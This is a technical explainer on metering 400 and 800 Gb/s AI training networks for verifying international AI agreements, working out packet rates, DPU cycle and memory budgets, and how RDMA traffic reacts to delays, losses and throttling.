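# Metering AI training networks at 400 and 800 gigabits per second: what network cards can count, classify and limit without slowing training

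## What it means to meter an AI training network

A company trains a large AI model on thousands of specialised processors called accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), with a handful in each server. Because the servers all work on the same model, they exchange intermediate results throughout the job over a network called the AI fabric. Its fast links run at 400 or 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in each direction, and 400 Gb/s equals 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

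Metering the fabric means counting, classifying, fingerprinting or limiting its traffic so that an outside party can check how the operator uses its chips. In the verification literature, the operator is the prover and the outside party is the verifier. The verifier could be a domestic regulator or, in the hardest case, a rival government that has signed an agreement on AI and suspects the other side of cheating. It might want evidence that a data centre is only serving finished models to customers and not training a new one. The prover is unlikely to hand over its code, its data or its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Traffic is attractive evidence in that case because its volume alone can distinguish some kinds of work from others.

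### Why training shows up in the traffic

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide a training job. Several groups of accelerators each hold a complete copy of the model and process different portions of the training text. Each group then computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each of the model's parameters. The groups must average their gradients before any of them updates its copy. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, derives from this that the groups have to combine an amount of data about as large as the model itself at each update. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, has no such step because each copy of the model works independently.

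*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the network traffic of training and inference for Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on a pod (a tightly connected group) of 128 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At two bytes per value, the gradients total roughly 810 GB, which the pod must send and receive every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 GB/s each way. The same pod doing inference would take in about 85 kilobytes of text per second, about 1.5 million times less. These figures are calculated from published figures on training, not measured, and cover only data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart also consider training methods that send 100 times less data 100 times less often. These would need 13.1 MB/s, still some 150 times the inference figure.

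A meter designed for the average traffic rate would fail many times a minute, because the traffic comes in bursts between periods of computation. Spread evenly over 128 network cards, the average of 131 GB/s is only about 1 GB/s per card, or 2% of a 400 Gb/s link. During a burst, Avesani and colleagues note, the rate can approach the full bandwidth of the link.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic at a lower speed, over a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link between two servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. Training averaged about 1 GB/s between the servers and inference about 10 kB/s. They then tried to hide a training run with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for many steps (here 500) before the two synchronise. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to around 100 GB, which shows that a verifier's margin for telling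 training from inference depends heavily on the training method.

The contrast holds for traffic between self-contained copies of a model but can fail for traffic inside one copy. *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), a draft in the archive of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes inference systems that load the network heavily. Some read the prompt on one set of servers and write the answer on another, so a single long prompt produces several gigabytes of intermediate state that must cross the network. Others spread one model over a dozen servers. A meter on every server's network card would record heavy traffic from honest inference of this kind, so the verifier has to choose the measurement boundary as carefully as the threshold.

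### What the proposals would do with the traffic

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, one of which is network taps, devices that copy a link's traffic to a monitor. Taps vetted by both sides would log a random sample of the data passing between servers, and trusted chips would compare the log with the workload the prover declared. Sampling is nearly unavoidable because, by the paper's calculation, the full traffic from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Establishing from such a log that the cluster ran only the declared code is, in the paper's words, "an unsolved problem".

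Scher and Thiergart propose a cruder method. Special network equipment would give each pod two settings, for example 1 megabit per second and the normal 400 Gb/s, and cameras and inspectors would confirm which one is active. A pod on the low setting could still answer text requests, but using it in a large training run would be impractically slow. This method doesn't require anyone to examine the content of the traffic.

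The third proposal comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a broad survey of verification methods by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025). Network hardware would make cryptographic commitments to all traffic. A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The prover could later bring the data to a neutral data centre, prove that it matches the string, and let agreed software examine it there. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the AI chip could be ready after perhaps several months of focused work, but they say many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the scheme at scale.

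Network measures are common in this literature. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Five included limits on bandwidth or latency, and four included verification devices outside the chip. The most detailed hardware design, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), places the device on the north-south links rather than the AI fabric. The north-south links connect the data centre to the outside world and typically run at 100 Gb/s. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya gives the reasons for avoiding the fabric. The fabric's links carry far more data, cost more to tap and tolerate delay badly. They also carry tensors, large arrays of numbers that mean little without a record of the job they belong to.

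### Four functions

The proposals require four functions, which differ in what the hardware must do for each packet (the unit in which data travels, at most a few kilobytes long in these networks).

Counting takes less work than classifying or limiting. For each packet, the device adds one to a packet total and the packet's length to a byte total. These totals leave out a good deal of detail. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a working Ethernet cluster for AI, the switch counters combined all the traffic in a pod, so the researchers could not assign bytes to individual jobs, and readings 60 seconds apart smoothed away bursts shorter than a second.

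Classifying means sorting traffic into kinds, such as training and inference, or declared and undeclared jobs. The device has to read some header fields, and either it or a computer behind it has to track sizes and timing across packets.

To fingerprint traffic, the device has to run every byte of the content through a calculation that produces a hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data changes. The commitments that Harack and colleagues propose would need fingerprinting, and the gateway of Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues needs it too.

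Limiting means holding traffic to an agreed rate, and blocking means discarding it. A rate cap takes less arithmetic than a hash, but the device must sit inline, on the path of the live traffic, and process each packet before it can go on. The other three functions can work on a copy of the traffic. If a meter working on a copy falls behind, the verifier loses evidence but the training job doesn't slow down, as it would with a limiter.

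### Collectives, and the links that carry them

Training software usually calls collectives, communication steps in which many accelerators exchange data together, rather than addressing messages one at a time. In an all-reduce, each accelerator contributes an array of numbers and receives the sum of all the arrays, which is how training software averages gradients. In an all-to-all, each accelerator sends a different piece of data to every other one.

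A common all-reduce method arranges *p* accelerators in a ring and cuts the *M*-byte array into *p* chunks. Each accelerator passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After *p* − 1 steps, every accelerator holds one finished chunk. The finished chunks then travel round the ring for another *p* − 1 steps until every accelerator has all of them. In total, each accelerator sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes. In Avesani and colleagues' example of a small model with 256 MB of gradients and eight GPUs, each GPU sends 448 MB to the same neighbour at every update. A verifier may be able to recognise this traffic because it is so repetitive.

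Not all training traffic reaches the fabric. Tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations inside each layer of the model over several GPUs, requires an all-reduce of 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds during one phase of the same example. Operators therefore usually keep this traffic on scale-up links, which are very fast direct connections between GPUs in the same server or rack, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. *InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a server with eight H100 GPUs that has NVLink at 900 GB/s inside and eight network links of 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) each to the outside. These outside links are part of the scale-out fabric, which carries gradients between copies of the model and passes results between servers that hold successive layers. AMD contrasts the fabric's highly synchronised flows with the mixed, unsynchronised traffic that data centres exchange with the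 outside world.

Scale-up traffic doesn't pass through network cards, so a meter in a card can't count or read it. More traffic goes uncounted as manufacturers extend scale-up links from single servers to whole racks of 72 GPUs. Baker and colleagues think tapping those links would be very difficult because the technology is proprietary and runs at terabytes per second.

### One write, from GPU to GPU

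On the scale-out fabric, accelerators exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. RDMA runs over either InfiniBand, a separate technology with its own switches, or RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which carries the same operations in Ethernet packets. Version 2 of RoCE also wraps those operations in the ordinary internet protocols UDP and IP.

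Each end of an RDMA connection has a queue pair, made up of a send queue, where software puts requests for the card to carry out, and a receive queue for incoming messages. When two servers set up a connection, they exchange queue pair numbers. The receiver also registers a region of its GPU memory and gives the sender an access key for it.

When a GPU has a chunk of gradients ready, the communication library puts a write request into the send queue with the data's location and length, the destination address and the key. The card fetches the data straight from GPU memory over the server's internal PCIe bus, so the server's main processor handles none of it. NVIDIA calls this direct path GPUDirect RDMA in the manual for one of its BlueField-3 cards. The card then cuts the chunk into packets, puts headers in front of each and sends them.

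A switch reads the outer headers, chooses an output port and, if its queues are long, sets a congestion mark. It doesn't need to read the RDMA headers. The receiving card checks the sequence number and a checksum, looks up the queue pair, verifies the key, places the data in the destination GPU's memory and then returns an acknowledgement. In a plain write, the card does not notify the receiving server's processor that data has arrived.

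A meter along this route could read the following:

| Part of the packet | Size in bytes | Readable information |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | Hardware addresses at the two ends of the current hop |
| IP header (version 4) | 20 | Source and destination address, packet length, priority class, congestion mark |
| UDP header | 8 | Destination port 4791, the sign of RoCE version 2; a source port that helps switches spread traffic over several paths |
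| Base transport header | 12 | Type of operation, destination queue pair, packet sequence number |
| RDMA extended header | 16 | Destination memory address, access key, length of the whole write |
| Payload | up to 4,096 | The gradients or other values, without labels |

In the standard form of a write, only the first packet has the extended header, which contains the length. A one-megabyte write takes 256 full packets, so a verifier's meter that samples packets at random will usually miss the length. No field identifies the job, the model or the collective. The sender's queue pair number is also absent, so the meter has to identify a connection by the two IP addresses and the destination queue pair. If the cards encrypt at the IP level with IPsec, devices further along the route can't read the UDP header or anything after it.

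### Inside a DPU

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor cores, memory and operating system, separate from those of the server around it. This separation makes DPUs appealing for verification, because metering software could in principle run on them beyond the reach of the server's own software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that a group called Amodo has prototyped a bandwidth limiter on DPUs.

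Researchers have studied NVIDIA's BlueField-3 more thoroughly than any other model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Datapath Accelerator Enhanced Off-path SmartNIC*, tested a version with two 200 Gb/s ports. Packets enter a fixed-function network pipeline, circuits that parse headers, carry out RDMA operations and move data at the speed of the link. An embedded switch directs each packet according to forwarding rules. The datapath accelerator, close to the pipeline on the same chip, has 16 small cores that can run 256 threads at once and are meant for short, simple work on packets. The card also has 16 Arm cores further from the pipeline, which run Linux and are general-purpose processors like those in phones and some servers.

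What a meter can do depends on where those general-purpose cores sit. In an on-path design, every packet goes through the cores, so software can examine everything, but the link can go no faster than the cores. BlueField-3 has an off-path design. Its embedded switch follows rules to deliver each incoming packet either to the server or to the Arm cores. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose as taking infrastructure tasks off the server's processor. RDMA packets for a GPU match a rule that keeps them in hardware from the port to the PCIe bus. They never reach the software on the Arm cores, even though that software may well have installed the rule.

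A meter in such a card can use the pipeline's counters and matching rules, which leaves RDMA traffic on its normal route. Alternatively, it can add a rule that sends packets, or copies of them, to one of the two groups of cores. Software there can be programmed to examine the packets in any way, but only as fast as the cores can receive them.

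## Calculating the time and memory available for each packet

An engineer can rule out many metering designs with arithmetic before buying hardware. The link speed and packet size determine the time between packets. The card's published specifications then show how many processor cycles and how much memory traffic are available in that time.

### How often packets arrive

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes long. The sender puts 8 bytes in front of each frame so that the receiver can synchronise, and leaves a gap equivalent to 12 bytes after it, so the frame occupies 84 bytes, or 672 bits, on the wire. A link running at 400 billion bits a second can therefore deliver about 595 million packets a second, or one every 1.7 nanoseconds (ns). Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, an engineering notebook on recording traffic for AI verification, gives the same packet rate.

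Gradients travel in much larger packets. A RoCE packet from the middle of a long write has 54 bytes of headers, up to 4,096 bytes of payload and two 4-byte checksums. The start marker and the gap between packets add 20 bytes, so a packet with a full payload occupies 4,178 bytes on the link. A full 400 Gb/s link carries about 12 million of these packets a second, or one every 84 ns.

Some networks don't allow packets that large. If the operator has kept Ethernet's ordinary limit of 1,500 bytes, RoCE can carry at most 1,024 bytes of payload per packet. Each packet then occupies 1,106 bytes, and the rate rises to 45 million packets a second.

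| Packet | Bytes on the wire | Rate at 400 Gb/s | Time for each | Rate at 800 Gb/s | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum frame | 84 | 595 million/s | 1.68 ns | 1,190 million/s | 0.84 ns |
| RoCE write of 64 bytes | 162 | 309 million/s | 3.2 ns | 617 million/s | 1.6 ns |
| RoCE, 1,024-byte payload | 1,106 | 45 million/s | 22 ns | 90 million/s | 11 ns |
| RoCE, 4,096-byte payload | 4,178 | 12 million/s | 84 ns | 24 million/s | 42 ns |

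Acknowledgements raise the packet rate without adding much data, since each occupies only 86 bytes on the wire. If the receiving cards acknowledged every large packet, a link busy in both directions would carry nearly 12 million acknowledgements a second each way. This would double the packet rate but use only 2% of the link's capacity. The usual increase is smaller because RDMA lets a card acknowledge several packets at once. Small messages matter more for a verifier. A training job rarely fills a link with 64-byte writes, but a dishonest prover could do so to overload a meter designed for large packets.

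### Processor cycles

According to NVIDIA's BlueField-3 user guide, the B3240, a DPU with two 400 Gb/s ports, has 16 Arm cores at 2,133 MHz. (An article on NVIDIA's developer site gives 2.3 GHz, which would raise the cycle counts by 8%.) If the card divides the packets on one fully loaded 400 Gb/s link evenly among the cores, each core receives one packet in sixteen. It then has 16 × 84 ns, or about 1.3 microseconds (2,850 cycles), for each packet with a 4,096-byte payload. It has about 750 cycles for each packet with a 1,024-byte payload and 57 for each minimum-size frame. These cycle counts are for traffic in one direction, and handling both would halve them.

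For a meter that reads the payload, cycles per byte is the more useful measure. The 16 cores supply 34 billion cycles a second and the link delivers 50 billion bytes a second, so there are about 0.7 cycles per byte.

Reading headers may fit into this budget because a processor fetches memory in 64-byte lines. The 54 bytes of headers fit in one line, while a complete large packet fills 65. If a fetch from the card's memory takes 100 ns, a typical delay for server memory, it takes 213 cycles. A program that fetches the headers, finds the connection's record in a table and updates it might wait for four fetches, or about 850 cycles, which fits into the 2,850 cycles available for a large packet. With 1,024-byte payloads, it doesn't fit unless the program requests data in advance, and with minimum frames the whole budget is shorter than one fetch.

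A core that reads the whole packet has 44 cycles for each line. It can avoid much of the wait for data by fetching lines in advance, but it also needs cycles for the calculation. To fingerprint the traffic, it would have to mix every 16 bytes into the hash in 11 cycles, leaving none for receiving the packet or writing a record. Amodo Design tried several hash functions on these 16 cores, and none reached 400 Gb/s.

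An even split between cores is optimistic for training traffic. Cards commonly assign packets to cores by the addresses and ports in their headers, so all the packets of one connection go to the same core. In a ring all-reduce, a GPU sends everything to the same neighbour, perhaps over only a few connections. Amodo Design had to vary the addresses in its test traffic to keep all the packets from going to one core. A single core handling all the traffic would have 178 cycles for each large packet, less time than one fetch from memory takes.

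The card's fixed-function circuits can take over some of the calculation. *TurboRetry* (2026), a study of defences against floods of connection requests, measured about 4 million calls a second from one BlueField-3 Arm core to the encryption circuit. Three cores could therefore make roughly one call for each large packet on a full link, but the card would still have to get the data to the circuit.

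The datapath accelerator's 256 threads would each have 21 microseconds for a large packet and 430 nanoseconds for a minimum-size frame. The accelerator's caches are backed by a 1 GiB region of the card's main memory. *Employ SmartNICs' Data Path Accelerators for Ordered Key-Value Stores* (2026), a study of databases that run on the accelerator, advises keeping memory accesses to a minimum.

*Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models the accelerator's limit as memory bandwidth. Its example is an attack detector that reads and updates 168 bytes of stored state for each packet it examines. On a full 400 Gb/s link carrying minimum-size frames, this would require 800 Gb/s of memory traffic. The accelerator sustains 200 Gb/s when its data fits in a 1.5 MB cache, enough to examine a quarter of the packets, but only 8 Gb/s when it doesn't, enough for 1%.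 For training traffic with 4,096-byte payloads, the same state would need only 16 Gb/s, which the accelerator can easily sustain if the meter's table stays in the cache. If the table is too large for the cache, the meter could examine only about half the packets. Chang and colleagues have not yet checked their model's predictions on a real card.

### Memory bandwidth

Software on the Arm cores can read a packet only after the card has stored it. At 400 Gb/s, storing one direction of traffic takes 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth and reading it back takes another 50 GB/s, for a total of 100 GB/s. The B3240's memory can transfer 16 bytes 5.6 billion times a second, a theoretical peak of 89.6 GB/s. NVIDIA's developer article gives 80 GB/s, and Chang and colleagues measured 610 Gb/s, or 76 GB/s. All three figures are below 100 GB/s, so the card can't store and read back even one direction of a full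 link.

This limit affects some designs that never look at the payload. Reading one line of headers from each large packet adds less than 1 GB/s, but a card that stores complete packets still has to write 50 GB/s. The memory can handle that for one direction of traffic but not for both. Hardware that cut each packet down to its headers before storing it would solve the problem for a meter working on a copy of the traffic. It wouldn't help an inline program, because the card has to read the complete packet back out of memory to send it on. A limiter running on the Arm cores would therefore need 100 GB/s for each direction.

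Hashing live traffic with the encryption circuit is even more demanding, because the data passes through memory when it arrives, again on its way to the circuit, and a third time when the circuit returns it with the hash. In Amodo Design's benchmark, the circuit's throughput levelled off at 162 Gb/s.

A cache could in principle reduce the load on main memory. BlueField-3 has 16 MB of system cache, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, and traffic at 50 GB/s would fill it in a third of a millisecond. If the card put arriving packets straight into the cache and the cores processed them immediately, most of the data would never need to go through main memory. Intel's server processors can receive data this way. Wahlgren and colleagues ran the same message-forwarding software on an Intel processor and on a BlueField-3 with a 100 Gb/s link. For a job that communicated 95 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more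 than a GB), the Intel processor loaded about a quarter of a GiB from main memory and BlueField-3 loaded 153 GiB. They concluded that the feature is either missing or switched off on BlueField-3's Arm cores.

On the AI fabric, a verifier would most expect to find the SuperNIC, a smaller BlueField-3 card than the B3240. NVIDIA offers it for RoCE traffic between GPU servers. Its 400 Gb/s models, the B3140H and B3140L, have eight cores at 2,000 MHz and a memory path half as wide as the B3240's, with a theoretical peak of 41.6 GB/s. These cards couldn't store the traffic from one direction of a full link, let alone read it back.

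These calculations assume a full link, but training may fill its links only in bursts. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each of the 128 cards would send about 6 GB in a training step of 6.2 seconds. A B3240 could store that burst in its 32 GB of memory and spend over 30 cycles on each byte before the next burst. A meter working on a copy of the traffic could use the pauses between bursts this way, if the traffic really is that sparse. However, Scher and Thiergart's figure covers only data parallelism, and a prover could deliberately keep the link busy to eliminate the pauses. An inline meter would gain little from them because postponing its work would delay the packets.

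### The PCIe bus

Data for a GPU must also cross the PCIe bus between the card and the server. A slot with 16 lanes carries about 64 GB/s each way in generation 5 and 128 GB/s in generation 6, before the bus's own overhead. A 400 Gb/s link needs 50 GB/s, so its normal traffic fits in a generation 5 slot. If the card also sent a full copy of the received traffic to the server's main processor for inspection, it would need 100 GB/s in the same direction, and the copy would compete with the training data for the bus. Sending a 16-byte record for each large packet instead would add only 0.2 GB/s.

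At 800 Gb/s, the normal traffic alone needs 100 GB/s, which only a generation 6 slot can carry. An older slot can also make a test misleading. Wahlgren and colleagues' servers had generation 4 slots, which carry at most 31.5 GB/s, or 252 Gb/s. A meter tested in such a server might seem to keep up with a 400 Gb/s link even though the server could never fill that link.

### BlueField-4 at 800 gigabits

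NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for BlueField-4 lists 64 Arm cores, up to 128 GB of memory and a generation 6 slot, but no clock speed, memory bandwidth or packet rate. At a chip conference, NVIDIA gave a clock speed of 1.7 GHz and memory bandwidth of 275 GB/s, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This bandwidth is consistent with Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, which cites NVIDIA as saying the card has three times BlueField-3's memory bandwidth.

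| One direction of a full link | BlueField-3 SuperNIC (B3140H/L), 400 Gb/s | BlueField-3 DPU (B3240), 400 Gb/s | BlueField-4, 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm cores | 8 at 2.0 GHz | 16 at 2.133 GHz | 64 at 1.7 GHz |
| Cycles per core for a packet with 4,096-byte payload | 1,340 | 2,850 | 4,550 |
| Cycles per core for a minimum frame | 27 | 57 | 91 |
| Cycles per byte, all cores | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
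| Memory bandwidth, vendor figure or theoretical peak | 41.6 GB/s | 80–89.6 GB/s | 275 GB/s |
| Bandwidth needed to store and re-read | 100 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| PCIe bandwidth each way | 64 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s |

BlueField-4 could store and re-read the traffic in one direction of its link. That should hold even if it delivers only 85% of its peak memory bandwidth, as the B3240 did when Chang and colleagues tested it. Both directions would need 400 GB/s, which is too much for its memory. A designer can't count on the cache to make up the difference. The card's cores come from NVIDIA's Grace processor, and when Wahlgren and colleagues tested a Grace server with an older network card, data loaded from main memory came to 48% of the data received. In the same test, the figure was 30% for BlueField-3 and close to zero for Intel.

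BlueField-4's position in the network is a bigger obstacle to metering the AI fabric than its speed. ServeTheHome reports that a compute tray in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system has four GPU scale-out links of 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) each, plus a separate 800 Gb/s link to the BlueField-4 DPU. Gradients use the scale-out links, which run through separate ConnectX-9 network cards. Together, the scale-out links carry 6.4 Tb/s, or 800 GB/s, almost three times the DPU's memory bandwidth. BlueField-4 can manage the ConnectX-9 cards and collect measurements from them through NVIDIA's Astra system, but a meter built on BlueField-4 would have to rely mostly on what the ConnectX-9 hardware can count.

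### What "line rate" means in a vendor's claim

A vendor's claim that a card performs a function at line rate means that the function doesn't slow the link, but the claim is hard to use without a packet size. A device that handles 12 million packets a second can fill a 400 Gb/s link with 4,096-byte payloads, but with minimum-size frames it would carry only 8 Gb/s, or 2% of the link. In a conference talk, NVIDIA promised line-rate networking for small packets on BlueField-4, but the datasheet gives no packet rate that a buyer could use to check this.

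The function may also be narrower than it sounds. NVIDIA claims line-rate performance at 400 Gb/s for AES-GCM, an encryption method that also produces a short tag much like a hash. Amodo Design points out that this applies to packets that the card processes as they pass through, without sending them to memory. The software learns only whether each packet passed the check. It can't extract the tag unless the card also copies the full packet to memory, so the fast path can't be used to build a log of hashes.

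Speeds quoted for several ports or directions also need careful reading. A 400 Gb/s link carries 400 Gb/s in each direction, so a meter for all its traffic has to process 800 Gb/s. The B3240 has two 400 Gb/s ports, but one PCIe generation 5 slot can't carry the traffic of both at full speed. The 7 Tb/s that NVIDIA advertises for BlueField-4 with Astra includes the four scale-out links that run through other cards.

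The limits of the hardware pipeline itself are difficult to calculate because documentation is missing. *XenoFlow* (2025), a study of load balancing on BlueField-3, found that NVIDIA specifies 64 to 128 packet-processing cores but doesn't describe what they can do. If there are 128, each has 215 ns for a minimum frame, which seems like enough for matching and counting, but benchmarks are needed to find how many rules that time allows. NVIDIA refers buyers to the software release notes for the functions available on a given card, so a function on the datasheet may not be available. To be useful to an auditor, a claim about a card's capacity would state the packets per second, the frame size, the functions and rules in use, the directions of traffic and the share of packets lost.

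### Which limit each function reaches first

Counting fits the per-packet time and memory limits most easily because the embedded switch does it without using the Arm cores or their memory. In Chang and colleagues' model, matching and metering use about 56 bytes of header and stored state per packet. With minimum-size frames at 400 Gb/s, this comes to 267 Gb/s, which is within the switch's 400 Gb/s capacity. The other functions fit only if the switch can do them too, or if the Arm cores handle only part of the traffic.

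| Function | What it must touch | First limit on BlueField-3 (B3240) at 400 Gb/s | First limit on BlueField-4 at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in the switch | A counter and the header fields that select it | Packet rate of the switch | Packet rate of the switch, unpublished |
| Classifying on the Arm cores | 54–70 bytes of headers and a record for each connection | Memory, if the card stores complete packets from both directions; cycles, if packets are small | Cycles, if packets are small |
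| Fingerprinting on the Arm cores | Every byte | Memory: 100 GB/s needed for one direction, 76 measured | Cycles (1.1 per byte) for one direction; memory for both |
| Limiting in the switch | Headers and a running total for each rule | Packet rate of the switch | Packet rate of the switch, unpublished |
| Limiting on the Arm cores | Headers, but the complete packet passes through memory | Memory: 100 GB/s needed for one direction | Memory, if both directions are full |

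## Setting the limit on harm: how RDMA traffic reacts to delay, loss and throttling

An inline meter, unlike one that works on a copy of the traffic, can delay, drop or reorder packets, or forward them too slowly. RDMA networks react strongly to all of these faults, and the reaction often does more harm than the fault itself.

### Pause frames

Standard RoCE recovers badly from lost packets, so operators try to prevent all loss. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) traces this weakness to InfiniBand's transport, which assumes the network delivers nearly every packet in order. Ethernet switches normally discard packets when their buffers fill. Priority flow control (PFC) avoids this by making the previous device pause sending.

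*RDMA over Commodity Ethernet at Scale* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes how PFC worked on Microsoft's 40 Gb/s network. Each switch port counts the bytes waiting in each of up to eight priority classes. When a count passes a threshold called XOFF, the port sends the neighbouring device a pause frame specifying the class and a duration, and the neighbour stops sending traffic in that class. When the count falls below a lower threshold, XON, the port sends another frame with a duration of zero, and the traffic resumes.

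Data keeps arriving while the pause frame travels, so the port reserves spare buffer space, called headroom. Over 300 metres of fibre, a signal takes about 1.5 microseconds (µs) each way, and in that round trip a 400 Gb/s link delivers 150 kB. If a metering box spliced into the cable passes all traffic but delays it by 1 µs in each direction, the port needs another 100 kB of headroom. If the operator hasn't allowed for that, the buffer can overflow and lose the packets that PFC is meant to protect.

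A pause stops a whole class of traffic on a link, including packets bound for idle destinations, a problem called head-of-line blocking. The paused switch's own buffers then fill, so it pauses its neighbours and the congestion spreads. *Congestion Control for Large-Scale RDMA Deployments* (Zhu, Eran and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect at 40 Gb/s. Four servers sent to one receiver while a fifth, the "victim", sent to a different machine. The victim should have had 20 Gb/s but got 10. When two more servers began sending to the congested receiver, the victim's rate fell to 4.5 Gb/s, even though their traffic shared no link with the victim's.

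The problem persists at 400 Gb/s. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip makers, reports a similar test on 16 servers with Broadcom's Thor Ultra cards. When seven servers sent to one, a victim connection to an idle server in the same rack got only 30 to 100 Gb/s.

### Congestion marks and rate control

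Zhu and colleagues designed DCQCN, a rate-control method, to slow individual connections before pauses become necessary. A switch with a long queue marks some packets using the standard explicit congestion notification (ECN) field. The receiving card notifies the sender when marked packets arrive, at most once every 50 µs per connection.

When a notification arrives, the sender stores its current rate *R* as a target and cuts the rate to *R*(1 − *α*/2), where *α* estimates how severe the congestion is. *α* starts at 1, decays when no notification arrives for 55 µs and moves back toward 1 with each new one. To recover, the sender halves the gap between its current rate and the target five times, then raises the target in fixed steps. A connection running at 400 Gb/s therefore drops to 200 at the first notification and, if no more notifications arrive, climbs back through 300, 350, 375 and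 388 to 394 Gb/s.

The thresholds determine which reaction comes first. On *SAKURAONE*, the working Ethernet cluster, switches start marking packets when a queue reaches 2 MB. The probability of a mark rises to 1% at 10 MB, and pausing starts at about 36.6 MB. At 1%, a switch marks a packet every 8 µs on a full 400 Gb/s link, often enough for one connection to trigger a notification in every 50 µs window.

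DCQCN is hard to tune for training. Gangidi, Miao and colleagues (2024) found in *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* that tighter marking thresholds slowed an all-reduce on 32 GPUs by about 5%. When Meta moved to 400 Gb/s, it left DCQCN off and ran for over a year with PFC alone, while its collective library limited how much data was in flight. Araujo and colleagues tried three recommended DCQCN profiles with 15 servers sending to one. The default profile let the network fall back on pause frames, while the two more aggressive ones lost about 10% and 20% of throughput. Tuning is harder still at Microsoft, which has three generations of network cards that implement DCQCN differently.

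*Impact of RoCE Congestion Control Policies on Distributed Training of DNNs* (2022) compared four such schemes with PFC alone and found little difference in overall training performance, which fits Meta's experience. For a meter, this means the same fault could trigger rate cuts in one cluster and pause frames in another, so a test on one cluster doesn't establish what would happen on others.

### When the meter is the bottleneck

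If packets reach an inline meter faster than it can forward them, its buffer fills, and it must either send pause frames or drop packets. The rest of the fabric can't distinguish this from a congested receiver. Guo and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary network cards and named it the slow-receiver symptom. Because of a bottleneck inside the card, many servers sent up to thousands of pause frames a second, even though their 64 Gb/s PCIe buses were faster than their 40 Gb/s links.

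A meter can cause this even if its capacity is far above the average load. Suppose the 6 GB that each card handles per step in Scher and Thiergart's example arrives in a single 120-millisecond (ms) burst, and the meter forwards 360 Gb/s. Excess data would accumulate at 5 GB/s and reach 600 MB by the end of the burst. With SAKURAONE's thresholds, the switch in front of the meter would begin marking packets after 0.4 ms and could begin pausing its neighbours after about 7 ms.

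Software can contain some of the damage from a slow receiver. Gangidi and colleagues restricted a receiver to 25% of its capacity on a 400 Gb/s network. Its card sent pause signals to the rack switch 75% of the time, but the switch absorbed the congestion and didn't pause the switches above it. It could do so because Meta's collective library lets a sender transmit only after the receiver announces that a buffer is free. The job still has to wait for the slow receiver, but unrelated traffic is safer. A meter that froze completely would be more dangerous. Meta's switches have a watchdog that detects pauses longer than 200 ms, which may come from a broken card or from a deadlock in which switches pause one another in a loop.

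### What one lost packet costs

RoCE numbers the packets on each connection. Under the usual recovery method, go-back-N, a receiver that finds a gap in the numbers rejects everything after it and reports the missing packet. The sender resends that packet and every later one, including those that had already arrived.

The waste depends on how much data is in flight. With a round trip of 10 µs, a 400 Gb/s link holds 500 kB, or about 120 packets with 4,096-byte payloads. If each loss forces the sender to resend all 120, then at a loss rate *p* it transmits 1 + 120*p* packets for each one delivered, and useful throughput falls to 1/(1 + 120*p*) of the link rate. A loss rate of 1 in 10,000 reduces useful throughput by about 1%, and 1 in 1,000 reduces it by about 11%. Faster links and longer round trips increase the waste. Meta measured a round trip of 22 µs on its unloaded production network.

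| Loss rate | 400 Gb/s, 10 µs | 800 Gb/s, 10 µs | 400 Gb/s, 22 µs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets in flight | 120 | 239 | 263 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% lost | 2.3% lost | 2.6% lost |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% lost | 19% lost | 21% lost |
| 1 in 100 | 55% lost | 71% lost | 72% lost |

These figures assume that one connection fills the link and that the receiver notices each gap at once. But if the last packet of a message is lost, no later packet arrives to reveal the gap, so the sender has to wait for a timer to expire. Gangidi and colleagues report that lost acknowledgements can cause timeouts on the order of milliseconds, hundreds of times the round-trip time.

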